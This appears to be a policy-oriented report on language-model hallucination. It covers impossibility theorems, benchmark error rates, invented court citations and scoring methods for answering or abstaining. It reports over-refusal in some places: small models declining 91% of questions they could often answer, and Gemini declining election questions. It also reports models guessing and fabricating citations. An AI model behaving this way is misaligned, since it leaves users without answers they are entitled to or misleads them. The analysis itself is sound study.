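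Standard results on such filters give the scale of the effect. Suppose a trillion book titles are plausible and a million of them are real. A filter that accepts 1% of the false titles needs about 6.6 bits of memory per real title, and it still accepts 10 billion false ones. Each extra bit per title halves that number. Storing the list exactly takes about 21 bits per title. So the false titles result from saving memory, and a developer can avoid them by using more memory or by having the model look titles up.

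### Training on true but unfamiliar facts

True data can make a model less accurate when the developer adds it during fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model had not learned in pretraining. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the others, and its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion as it learned them.

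*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) repeated the test with a control. The researchers fine-tuned a model on questions about familiar and unfamiliar facts, then tested it on familiar facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy rose to 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, while the model was mostly learning the format of the questions. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left those facts out, so the unfamiliar facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself.

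*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found the same pattern with facts about individuals. Fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what the model had learned about earlier ones, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old examples back in helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier research that describes a possible mechanism. After learning a new fact, a model becomes more likely to give its answer even where it is irrelevant. For example, a model that had just learned that someone was born in Leeds might start naming Leeds as other people's birthplace.

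These experiments tested what models could answer from their parameters alone, so they do not show that a chatbot with a search tool would be affected as much. They do expose a gap in rules such as China's, which require providers to check fine-tuning data for mistakes. Data could pass every such check and still make the model give more false answers. A developer would also need to test which facts the model already has and measure its accuracy on them during training. New facts may be better supplied through retrieval.

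### The computability argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the most widely quoted claim of inevitability, and its argument does not depend on data. It defines an imaginary world in which a "ground truth" function gives the right answer to every possible input. Both this function and the model are computable, meaning that a program can work out their outputs in a finite time. A hallucination is any difference between the model's output and the right answer. The paper proves that no model can match every possible ground truth, so a model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate.

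The proof lists all the models and all the questions, then constructs a truth that contradicts the models one after another. The table shows the start of such a list, with numbers as answers. The right answer to question 1 is the smallest number that model 1 does not give as its answer to that question. The right answer to question 2 is the smallest number that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives for question 2, and so on.

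| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Question 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Model 3 gets the first two questions right but question 3 and every later one wrong. Every model likewise fails from the question matching its place in the list onwards, so each is wrong infinitely often. Better training doesn't help, because the improved model is also in the list. According to Cossio, the theorem covers any set of models that a program could list, which includes all currently proposed models whose running time stays within a fixed power of the input's length.

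The proof is valid, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. The answers in the table count as right only because somebody chose them to contradict the models. Nothing suggests that facts such as birthdays or chemical symbols are set this way. The ground truth is also computable, so some program outside the list answers every question correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't identify a question that every possible system must get wrong.

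In this proof, "hallucination" also covers more than any regulator would call false content. Each question has exactly one right answer, so "I don't know" and a correct answer in different words both count as hallucinations, though neither would break a rule against false statements.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) fixes this by letting the system abstain. A system that abstains on everything never hallucinates, so the paper examines how many questions an error-free system can be guaranteed to answer. Computability theory sets a limit. Some computer programs print "yes" or "no" and then stop, while others run forever. No system that always replies in a finite time can correctly predict the output of every program that stops. Such a system, if it never makes a mistake, must say "I don't know" about infinitely many programs that do print an answer.

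This is a real limit, but it concerns questions that hardly anyone asks a chatbot. It also leaves the system a truthful reply.

### Whether the error rate can be made negligible

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the computability theorem and prove a stronger version, in which a single ground truth is enough to make every computable model fail. But they object that the theorem concerns how many questions a model gets wrong, regardless of how often users ask them. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on, then all the questions after the twentieth together come up less than once in a million. A model that answers the first twenty correctly and all the others incorrectly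 would get infinitely many questions wrong, but users would see a wrong answer less than once in a million times.

Their own theorem is that, with enough good training data, a suitable method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. This holds for every ground truth and pattern of questions.

The result depends on demanding assumptions. Every answer in the training data must be acceptable, although according to the paper the result essentially holds if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. The training questions must also follow the same pattern as the questions users will ask, which excludes questions about laws passed after the training data ends.

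The amount of data is a bigger problem. The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer it sees and returns an empty reply to anything else. The program works once its training data covers nearly all the questions likely to arise. In the worst case, the data must cover nearly every string of characters up to some length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion strings of ten characters, nearly 12 times the number of tokens in Yandex's training collection. The number of strings as long as the question "On what date did China's Interim Measures take effect?" has 78 digits.

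A cleverer method would not avoid this. Suzuki and colleagues also proved that, below a certain amount of data, which likewise grows exponentially, every training method has a worst case in which its expected error rate is at least one-half. They acknowledge that the numbers are so large because the proof assumes nothing about language. Real questions are far from random strings, and a model that has learned addition doesn't need to see every sum. But a proof that relied on the structure of language would have to show how much that structure helps, which the theorem doesn't do.

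The reply succeeds as a rebuttal. If a chatbot gives a wrong date, the cause lies in its data or training, and the developer can't blame the theory of computation. But the reply doesn't work as a forecast, because it doesn't show that any achievable amount of data would bring the error rate below 1%, or any other figure.

Suzuki and colleagues count an empty reply as a hallucination unless the ground truth allows it. A rule against false statements would permit empty replies, so a program that gave only memorised true answers would comply from the first day, though it would be silent most of the time.

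### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, thinks that both sides of this dispute assume too orderly a world. He agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that errors can become rare when future questions resemble past ones. But he argues that a generally intelligent system has to deal with unlimited time, space and kinds of task, and its past experience can't guarantee that it will be right in new situations. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed every morning, concludes that it always will be, and is then slaughtered by the farmer.

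Xu distinguishes two types of hallucination. In false memorisation, a model contradicts a fact in its training data. A developer can in principle correct this error. In false generalisation, a model extends what it has learned to a new case and produces a false output. He considers this inevitable, because several extensions always fit what the model has learned equally well. A second model trained to catch the errors would also have to generalise, so it would sometimes fail too.

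This definition is narrower than a regulator's because Xu does not count outdated knowledge as hallucination. His example is a system that names Chang'an, an ancient capital, as the capital of China. That answer would still break a rule that requires true content.

The weak point is his treatment of abstention. When he criticises the computability argument, he says that a model can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by admitting that it can't solve the problem. In his own argument he rejects this option because, he says, nobody wants an intelligent machine that only repeats its records. A system with the rules "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1\*2. That is a reasonable demand, but it is a demand for usefulness. A regulator could decide that for some subjects, such as drug doses, it prefers no answer to an inferred one that might be wrong.

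His example also shows that some generalisation is safe. A calculator can get every sum right without a list of them because it follows a proven procedure. Other generalisations have no such guarantee, but a model can present them as estimates. "The farmer will probably bring food tomorrow" would have been defensible even on the turkey's last evening. Xu therefore gives good reason to expect a system that confidently answers everything to be wrong sometimes. He doesn't show how often, and his argument would apply equally to a human expert.

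### Karpowicz's impossibility theorem

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks inside the model instead. He treats the production of an answer as an auction in which the model's components, each with part of the knowledge, bid to influence the result. He wants four things from the auction:

- Each component reports its knowledge truthfully.
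- The combined answer contains no more confidence than the components supplied.
- Every component with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

According to the theorem, no way of combining the components can satisfy all four when the knowledge is contested. Knowledge is contested, roughly, when all the components share some relevant fact and compete to express it. Without this competition, this obstacle does not arise. Karpowicz warns that researchers have to check whether the condition holds for a particular model and question, and leaves such tests to later work.

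Karpowicz also analyses transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which add up scores from different components. If two components each give 70% to "yes" and 30% to "no", adding their scores multiplies the odds, so the combined confidence in "yes" is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. He counts an answer as a hallucination when it has this kind of excess confidence.

The 84% figure is exactly right if the two components had independent evidence and no reason to favour either answer beforehand, but it is too high if both relied on the same evidence. Karpowicz acknowledges that the measured excess changes when an analyst divides the same model into components differently, even though the output stays the same. He also says that the theorem does not prove that any output is factually wrong, and he allows for "lucky" hallucinations that are correct. The theorem therefore does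 not address what a regulator would be testing if it checked whether answers are true.

Karpowicz's own example makes the theorem seem less of an obstacle to requiring true outputs. A user asks how negotiations between two countries ended, and the model has information that they were discussing a trade agreement but none about the outcome. It could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the result. Karpowicz accepts that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge. His complaint is that users may find it irritating and unsatisfying, but no rule about truth requires an answer to satisfy the user.

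He says no internal signal can certify in the worst case that an answer is true, because truth depends on the world outside the model. His more useful point for lawmakers is that if someone supplies an approved body of evidence, a program can, under certain conditions, check whether an answer stays within what that evidence implies. This check guarantees faithfulness to the evidence rather than truth, and it moves the burden from the model to whoever approves the evidence.

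### Which guarantees remain possible

The theorems rule out only the strongest of the five guarantees ranked earlier, a promise of no false output ever, and only for a system that must attempt every question. China's April 2023 draft required generated content to be true but did not require a chatbot to answer. A system that looked up verified answers and declined everything else could have complied, provided its developer kept the answers correct and current. That is feasible for a legal handbook but not for everything people ask a general chatbot.

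A rule could still set a ceiling on the error rate, but how low that ceiling can be depends partly on whether refusals count as errors. No calibrated base model can meet a ceiling well below its share of one-off facts. A post-trained assistant has no such floor if refusals don't count as errors. If they do, questions that nobody can answer create a new floor. For example, if 5% of the questions in a test ask for unlisted birthdays, even a perfect system would fail nearly 5% of the test. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, makes the related point that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable. Finding out how low a ceiling developers could meet in practice requires measurement.

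The theorems do not apply to the three weaker guarantees (a duty of effort, a duty to aim at truth and a duty to disclose limits), but they do affect what counts as a good excuse. A developer whose chatbot invents a birthday can't defend itself by saying that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, because the chatbot could have said "I don't know". A regulator also can't infer from the invented birthday that the developer was careless with its training data, because a model trained only on true statements could have produced it too.

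## How often current models give false answers

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, gave false answers to about 12% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its hallucination rate on the same test was about 57%. The two rates differ because they divide the same errors by different totals. A law with a ceiling of 20% would allow the model if it used the first measure and ban it if it used the second.

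### One set of answers, several error rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the test. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer without web search or other tools. A separate model compares each response with an answer key and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

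The company publishes three figures, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

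Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions incorrectly. It declined or gave a partial answer on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/(12 + 9), or about 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the exact rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

The 57% excludes every question the model got right. It measures how often the model gives a false answer when it lacks the right one, so it is useful to engineers who want to reduce guessing. It is much less useful to a user who wants to know whether the next answer will be true, and it can get worse when a model improves. Fable 5.2 now declines or only partly answers nine questions in every hundred. If it learned the answers to five of those, it would still give 12 false answers per hundred questions, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 75% (12/16).

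Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4% on the same version of the test. Its accuracy can be estimated from another result. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced v1.1 in October, the highest net score was 48, for Claude Opus 5.5. Argon's score was therefore no higher than that. If *a* is Argon's accuracy, then

*a* − 0.04(1 − *a*) ≤ 0.48,

so *a* is at most about 50%. Argon's false answers were 4% of the remaining questions, which is between 2% and 4% of the whole test. Fable 5.2 thus answers at least 29 more questions in every hundred correctly than Argon does, and also gives 8 to 10 more false answers.

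*Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives more complete figures for Argon from v1, the previous version of the test. The table shows them beside those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The columns for false answers, partial or declined answers, and the share of attempts are calculated from the published figures. The share of attempts counts partial answers as declined.

| Model and test version | Correct | False | Partial or declined | False, as a share of attempts | Hallucination rate | Net score |
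|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (v1) | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 13% | 15% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra (v1) | 63% | 19% | 18% | 23% | 51% | 43 |

Argon and Astra have almost the same net score, but Astra gave two and a half times as many false answers. Under a rule that allowed false answers to at most 10% of questions, Argon would pass and Astra would fail. Under a rule that required at least 60% accuracy, the results would be reversed. Argon's accuracy was five points below that of an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a regulator that looked only at accuracy would have judged Argon to be worse.

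The net score is a compromise between these aims, but it subtracts as much for a false answer as it adds for a correct one, so a model gains on average from any guess that is more than 50% likely to be right. Equal weighting may be reasonable for trivia questions, but a regulator would want a much larger penalty for false answers about drug doses.

A model with very little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on v1.1, at 8%.

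Journalists sometimes misreport what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model, hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. The 4.2% is a share of only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so the article overstates how often it hallucinates. The same mistake about Fable 5.2 would raise its reported rate from 12% of all questions to 57%.

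### How the test and the models have changed

The first version of AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) appeared in November 2025 with 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. For v1.1, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or contained errors. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, and the median change was 0.6.

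Argon's hallucination rate changed far more, from 15% to 4%. The revision may explain part of this, because a cautious model makes few real errors, and a handful of faulty questions can then account for a large share of the errors counted against it. Google may also have updated the model between the two tests.

When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models tested gave more false answers than correct ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score only slightly above zero and a hallucination rate of 48%, which together imply that it answered about a third of the questions correctly and nearly a third falsely. A year later, Anthropic's best model answers 12% of the questions falsely, on a version of the test that most models find slightly harder. Its hallucination rate is nevertheless higher, at 57%, so this improvement would have counted as a decline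 under a law based on that rate.

Longer reasoning seems to make little difference to how often a model gives false answers when it can't look anything up. Fable 5.2 gave false answers to about 12% of questions at its highest reasoning setting and about 13% at each of the next two.

### Questions about voting, public services and money

AA-Omniscience uses difficult questions and doesn't allow web searches. Most people use chatbots that can search, and they ask about things more relevant to their own lives. Several groups have tested chatbots on such questions, mostly with smaller samples.

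The day before the November 2026 US midterm elections, left-wing, centrist and right-wing newsrooms reported that chatbots were giving voters bad information. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of coverage by eight outlets, found that the error rates in these stories came from different studies, question sets and months. A reader who compared two of the stories could easily have concluded that chatbots were getting better or worse when only the questions had changed. Averages across several chatbots can also mislead. If one of seven chatbots answered a third of voters' questions wrongly and the other six answered 5% wrongly, the average error rate would be about 9%, which would misrepresent all seven.

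A high score on AA-Omniscience would not guarantee good answers to voters' questions, because voting rules differ between states and can change shortly before an election. A model that recalls law very accurately could still give a deadline from the previous election.

Full Fact studied similar problems in Britain for a benchmark published in October 2026. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. A Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, lists them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. For this first report, people marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the answers were factual, open about sources and uncertainty, current, consistent over time and balanced on civic matters.

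Full Fact called the results mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the sensitive questions. However, some presented old policies or figures as current. In a few cases a chatbot gave materially different answers to the same question, and one failed to give a coherent answer. Headlines were harsher than the report, such as Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

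Twenty-two questions are too few to establish a reliable error rate. If a chatbot got two of them wrong, its error rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%. Asking them every day for ten weeks produces up to 70 answers to each question, but the sample is still only 22 questions. Repetition does expose unstable answers. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on six days out of seven, an inspector who asks once will probably find nothing wrong, although a seventh of the people who ask it will receive a false answer.

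In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) ran a harder test, asking chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online. It asked before and after publishing its own articles about them, and several models repeated misinformation both times. Full Fact chose this material because it was misleading people, so the results are weak evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary questions. But they show that publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop chatbots from repeating misinformation.

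The Open Data Institute's CitizenQuery-UK benchmark tested models' answers about British public services against the government's website. Every model's answers varied greatly in quality, with a long tail of bad ones that an average score can hide. If nine in ten answers about capital gains tax are excellent and the tenth is badly wrong, the average looks good, but one taxpayer in ten files an incorrect return. The researchers also found that giving models example answers to imitate made their answers shorter and less accurate, so the way a user phrases a request can change the error rate.

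Some errors would cost people money. When Which? asked about airline passengers' rights, Copilot wrongly said that people are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed. Meta's chatbot gave the wrong time limits and amounts for delay compensation.

The highest recent figure also concerns money. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported in September that major models had failed to answer 57% of financial questions correctly. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate also happens to be 57%, but Randall's figure is a share of all the questions. It may include refusals and incomplete answers, so the share of false answers may be well below 57%, and the headline may overstate the problem. On AA-Omniscience, for example, Fable 5.2 failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly but gave false answers to only 12%.

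### Questions about the news

In a larger study, the BBC and other public broadcasters checked four chatbots' answers to news questions for "significant issues" (Tech Brew, *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems*, October 2025). The table gives the share of answers with any such issue and the share with a sourcing problem, such as a wrong attribution or no source.

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Sourcing problem | Difference |
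|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 4 points |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 22 points |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 12 points |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

Gemini did by far the worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. But if every sourcing problem counted as significant, only 4% of its answers had a significant issue and no sourcing problem, the lowest figure of the four products. The 76% is therefore not a rate of false answers. The 4% doesn't prove that Gemini was the most accurate either, because an answer with a bad source can also contain a false claim. These products could rank in opposite orders under a rule about truth and a rule about citing sources.

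The study found false claims, such as a Perplexity answer that surrogacy was illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law does not regulate it. But the results are more than a year old, and all four companies have since changed their models.

An earlier BBC test has the same difficulty. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes how 45 journalists marked four chatbots' answers to 100 news questions in December 2024 on seven criteria, including impartiality, context and the separation of fact from opinion. Tech Brew summarised the result as errors in 51% of answers, but an answer could do badly on several of these criteria without stating anything false. The four chatbots in the later study averaged about 45%, but that study was larger, so the fall from 51% is weak evidence of improvement.

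Accuracy also varies by language. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, tested six chatbots on stories from six regional BBC services, and they did worse in Hindi. Only one of the six services publishes in English, but nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, with English Wikipedia first. Someone who asks in Hindi about a local event may therefore get an answer drawn from a foreign summary of it, a problem that an English-only test would miss.

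### Faithfulness to documents

Summaries are an easier task, because the model is given the source. Vectara, a company that sells search software, ranks models by how often their summaries contain claims that the source doesn't support. Voss reports that in Vectara's July 2026 figures, the rate was 7% for GPT 5.4, 5% for Mistral's model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are older than the ones at the top of AA-Omniscience.

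Longer documents are harder for models. GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI that Artificial Analysis also runs, has 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages of documents. Each model attempts every task five times, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion on a checklist. As of October 2026, the best model passed 33% of its attempts.

A model that passes only a third of its attempts may still meet most of the individual criteria, because the tasks average about 13 criteria each. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all 13 in about a third of its attempts (0.92^13 ≈ 0.34).

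The GDP.pdf grader checks the answer against each criterion without seeing the source document. It can detect that a required figure is missing or wrong, but it may miss an invented detail that no criterion mentions. An answer can therefore score low because of omissions alone, or score high despite containing false statements.

Artificial Analysis and the legal AI company Harvey built a stricter test for legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, in which models produce documents for 120 tasks in 24 areas of law. Three AI judges assess each document, and the test compares it with the task's source material. A document that meets every other criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. If 80% of a model's documents met every other criterion but a quarter of those contained a material hallucination, the model would score 60%.

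This comes close to a duty of result for each document, which suits legal work because one invented precedent can discredit an entire brief. But the standard's strictness depends largely on what "material" means. A wrong page number might not count, while a wrong court probably would, so a regulator that borrowed this standard would have to specify which errors are material.

Citations can be less reliable than the answers they support, so a footnote may be a poor reason to trust an answer. Voss describes an October 2026 study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which the three lowest-ranked platforms had a higher error rate for citations than for answers overall.

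### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed documents that cite cases invented by a chatbot. By June 2026, a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases involving such citations, up from about 200 a year earlier, according to Voss, who doesn't name the tracker. In one of these cases, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after citing 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The count is best treated as approximate, because Voss misreads the hallucination rate of Gemini 4 Carbon in the same article.

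Even an exact count would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with AI. A count of 1,598 would be about 0.16% of a million documents, or 3.2% of 50,000. The count also includes only the fabrications that somebody noticed, and a brief with one false citation counts the same as a brief with 15.

The eightfold increase is similarly hard to interpret. Lawyers may be using chatbots more, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, so the count could have risen even if models became more accurate over the same year. The count also partly measures human carelessness, because in each case someone filed the document without checking it properly.

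The count shows that the problem is common enough to burden courts and that warnings alone have not stopped it. Many similar errors may occur outside the courts, where no opponent has a reason to check the references. In October 2025, for example, Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of the about A$440,000 it had charged for a government review, because the review contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation.

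### What a regulator would have to put in writing

Much of the variation in error rates comes from the difficulty of the questions. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that ChatGPT-4o correctly answered 78% of questions about the 2024 British general election. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, correctly answered only 58% of the knowledge questions in HLE-Diamond, a 2026 test designed to challenge experts. If a rule capped the error rate without specifying the questions, the developer could choose easy ones.

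The fairest sample would consist of questions people actually ask, in the languages they use, with extra weight for subjects where a false answer does serious harm. Privacy concerns make such a sample hard to collect, and it would differ between products, since a chatbot for lawyers and one for schoolchildren receive different questions. A regulator could set separate limits on the rate of false answers for a few defined subjects, such as voting rules or state benefits, rather than one limit for everything.

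The test would also have to specify the system, because the same model can behave differently in an app, through a developer interface, or at different settings. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model had a higher hallucination rate than Argon. At its medium reasoning setting, Carbon now has the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, slightly below Argon's. The test should cover the version and settings that users get by default, and the developer should repeat it after each substantial update.

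Tests should also give a model the same web access it has in ordinary use. Testing without search measures what the model has learned rather than how the whole product performs. Artificial Analysis defends such tests by arguing that a model needs some knowledge to search well. In its example, a model is asked about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to software. A model that expands the abbreviation as "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. That is a good reason for developers to test without search, but a law that protects users should be based on tests of the final answers they receive.

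The rule must also define a false answer. Full Fact's annotators marked down missing caveats and outdated information, while the broadcasters counted missing sources. Both choices are defensible, but a figure that includes these faults can't be compared with one that counts only false claims. The Reuters Institute warns that different ways of judging a chatbot's accuracy lead to different results. In its own study, some of the answers it didn't count as correct were partly right, so ChatGPT-4o's rate of entirely false answers was below 22%.

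Graders make mistakes, and these matter most when a system is good. Suppose a system gives false answers to 2% of questions and correct answers to the rest, and a grader judges 98% of both kinds correctly. It will mark

0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 3.9%

of the answers as false, almost double the true rate. AI graders make large tests affordable, but people should check every answer that a grader marks as false, along with a sample of those it accepts. For 3,000 questions and a system this accurate, that would mean about 120 apparent errors. The answer key also needs a date, because the right answers can change.

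The rule would also need to set a minimum share of questions that a model must answer. In the 2024 study, Google's Gemini often declined to answer questions about the election, which reduced its false answers but left voters without help.

Finally, the test questions would have to be updated as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now master within months tests that were meant to last for years. A ceiling tied to an old test would soon be too easy to meet. But if the regulator switched to harder questions, a developer could break the rule without its model getting any worse. To prevent this, the regulator could test the same models on both versions and adjust the ceiling by the difference in scores.

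Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but also makes it harder for developers to check that they comply. AA-Omniscience offers a reasonable solution. The company behind it publishes a sample of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the average difference between scores on the two sets was only 0.2 points. The company also retires published questions, since they may turn up in later training data.

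A complete rule might require the default version of a chatbot to give false answers to no more than 3% of a private set of 3,000 questions about state benefits, and to decline no more than 20%. With that many questions, the margin of error around 3% is about 0.6 percentage points either way. Nobody has published such a test, so which chatbots would pass is unknown. On the harder questions of AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.2 would fail because 12% of its answers are false. Argon and Carbon would probably meet or come close to the limit on false answers, but would probably decline too many questions. Their hallucination rates are near 4% and their net scores are outside the top three, so neither can have answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly. They left roughly a third or more unanswered or only partly answered.

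## Methods that reduce false answers and what they cost

A developer whose chatbot gives too many false answers can train it to decline more questions, let it look up information, check its answers before users see them, or restrict it to tasks where software or people can catch mistakes. All of these methods help to some extent, but most also prevent some right answers, and few come with a guarantee that a regulator could enforce.

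### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that declines when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

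Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scoring affects what they release. Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem using the results of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

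o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many false answers. The last row shows that GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it declined to answer some questions, not because it had learned fewer facts. By declining, it gave up about 6 right answers in every hundred questions and avoided about 56 false ones. Most people would probably accept that trade, but it lowers a model's position on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

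### Setting a confidence threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

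points from answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 0.9/0.1 = 9 points at a threshold of 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

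| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer under the lower threshold and decline under the higher one. The net score on AA-Omniscience corresponds to a threshold of only 0.5.

As the confidence threshold rises, a model loses more right answers for each false one it avoids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 99% sure of its answers to 60 questions, 80% sure of 20 and 30% sure of another 20, and that these figures are accurate. If it answers everything, it gives about 19 false answers. With a threshold of 0.75, it declines the 20 questions it is least sure of, which loses 6 right answers and prevents 14 false ones. With a threshold of 0.9, it declines another 20, which loses 16 more right answers and prevents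 only 4 more false ones. The higher threshold is probably worthwhile for drug doses, but probably not for film trivia.

### Whether models follow the threshold

Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said in a talk on the paper that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. However, a threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate and the model acts on it. When Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in SimpleQA questions, four leading models from 2025 declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

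Smaller models can appear to follow the rule when they are mostly reacting to its wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then made almost no difference.

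Those models could answer between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly when they had to answer, so by declining 91% they withheld most of the correct answers they could have given. A regulator who saw only the high refusal rate might have concluded that the models were careful.

A common method of reinforcement learning can cancel out an increase in the penalty for wrong answers. The model writes several answers to a question, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, right answers receive 1 and wrong answers receive −1. At 0.9, they receive 1 and −9. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so this group has the same effect on training at either threshold.

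*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) removed the division and gradually scaled down the largest rewards and penalties to keep training stable. The paper's 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the stated target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the 90% target.

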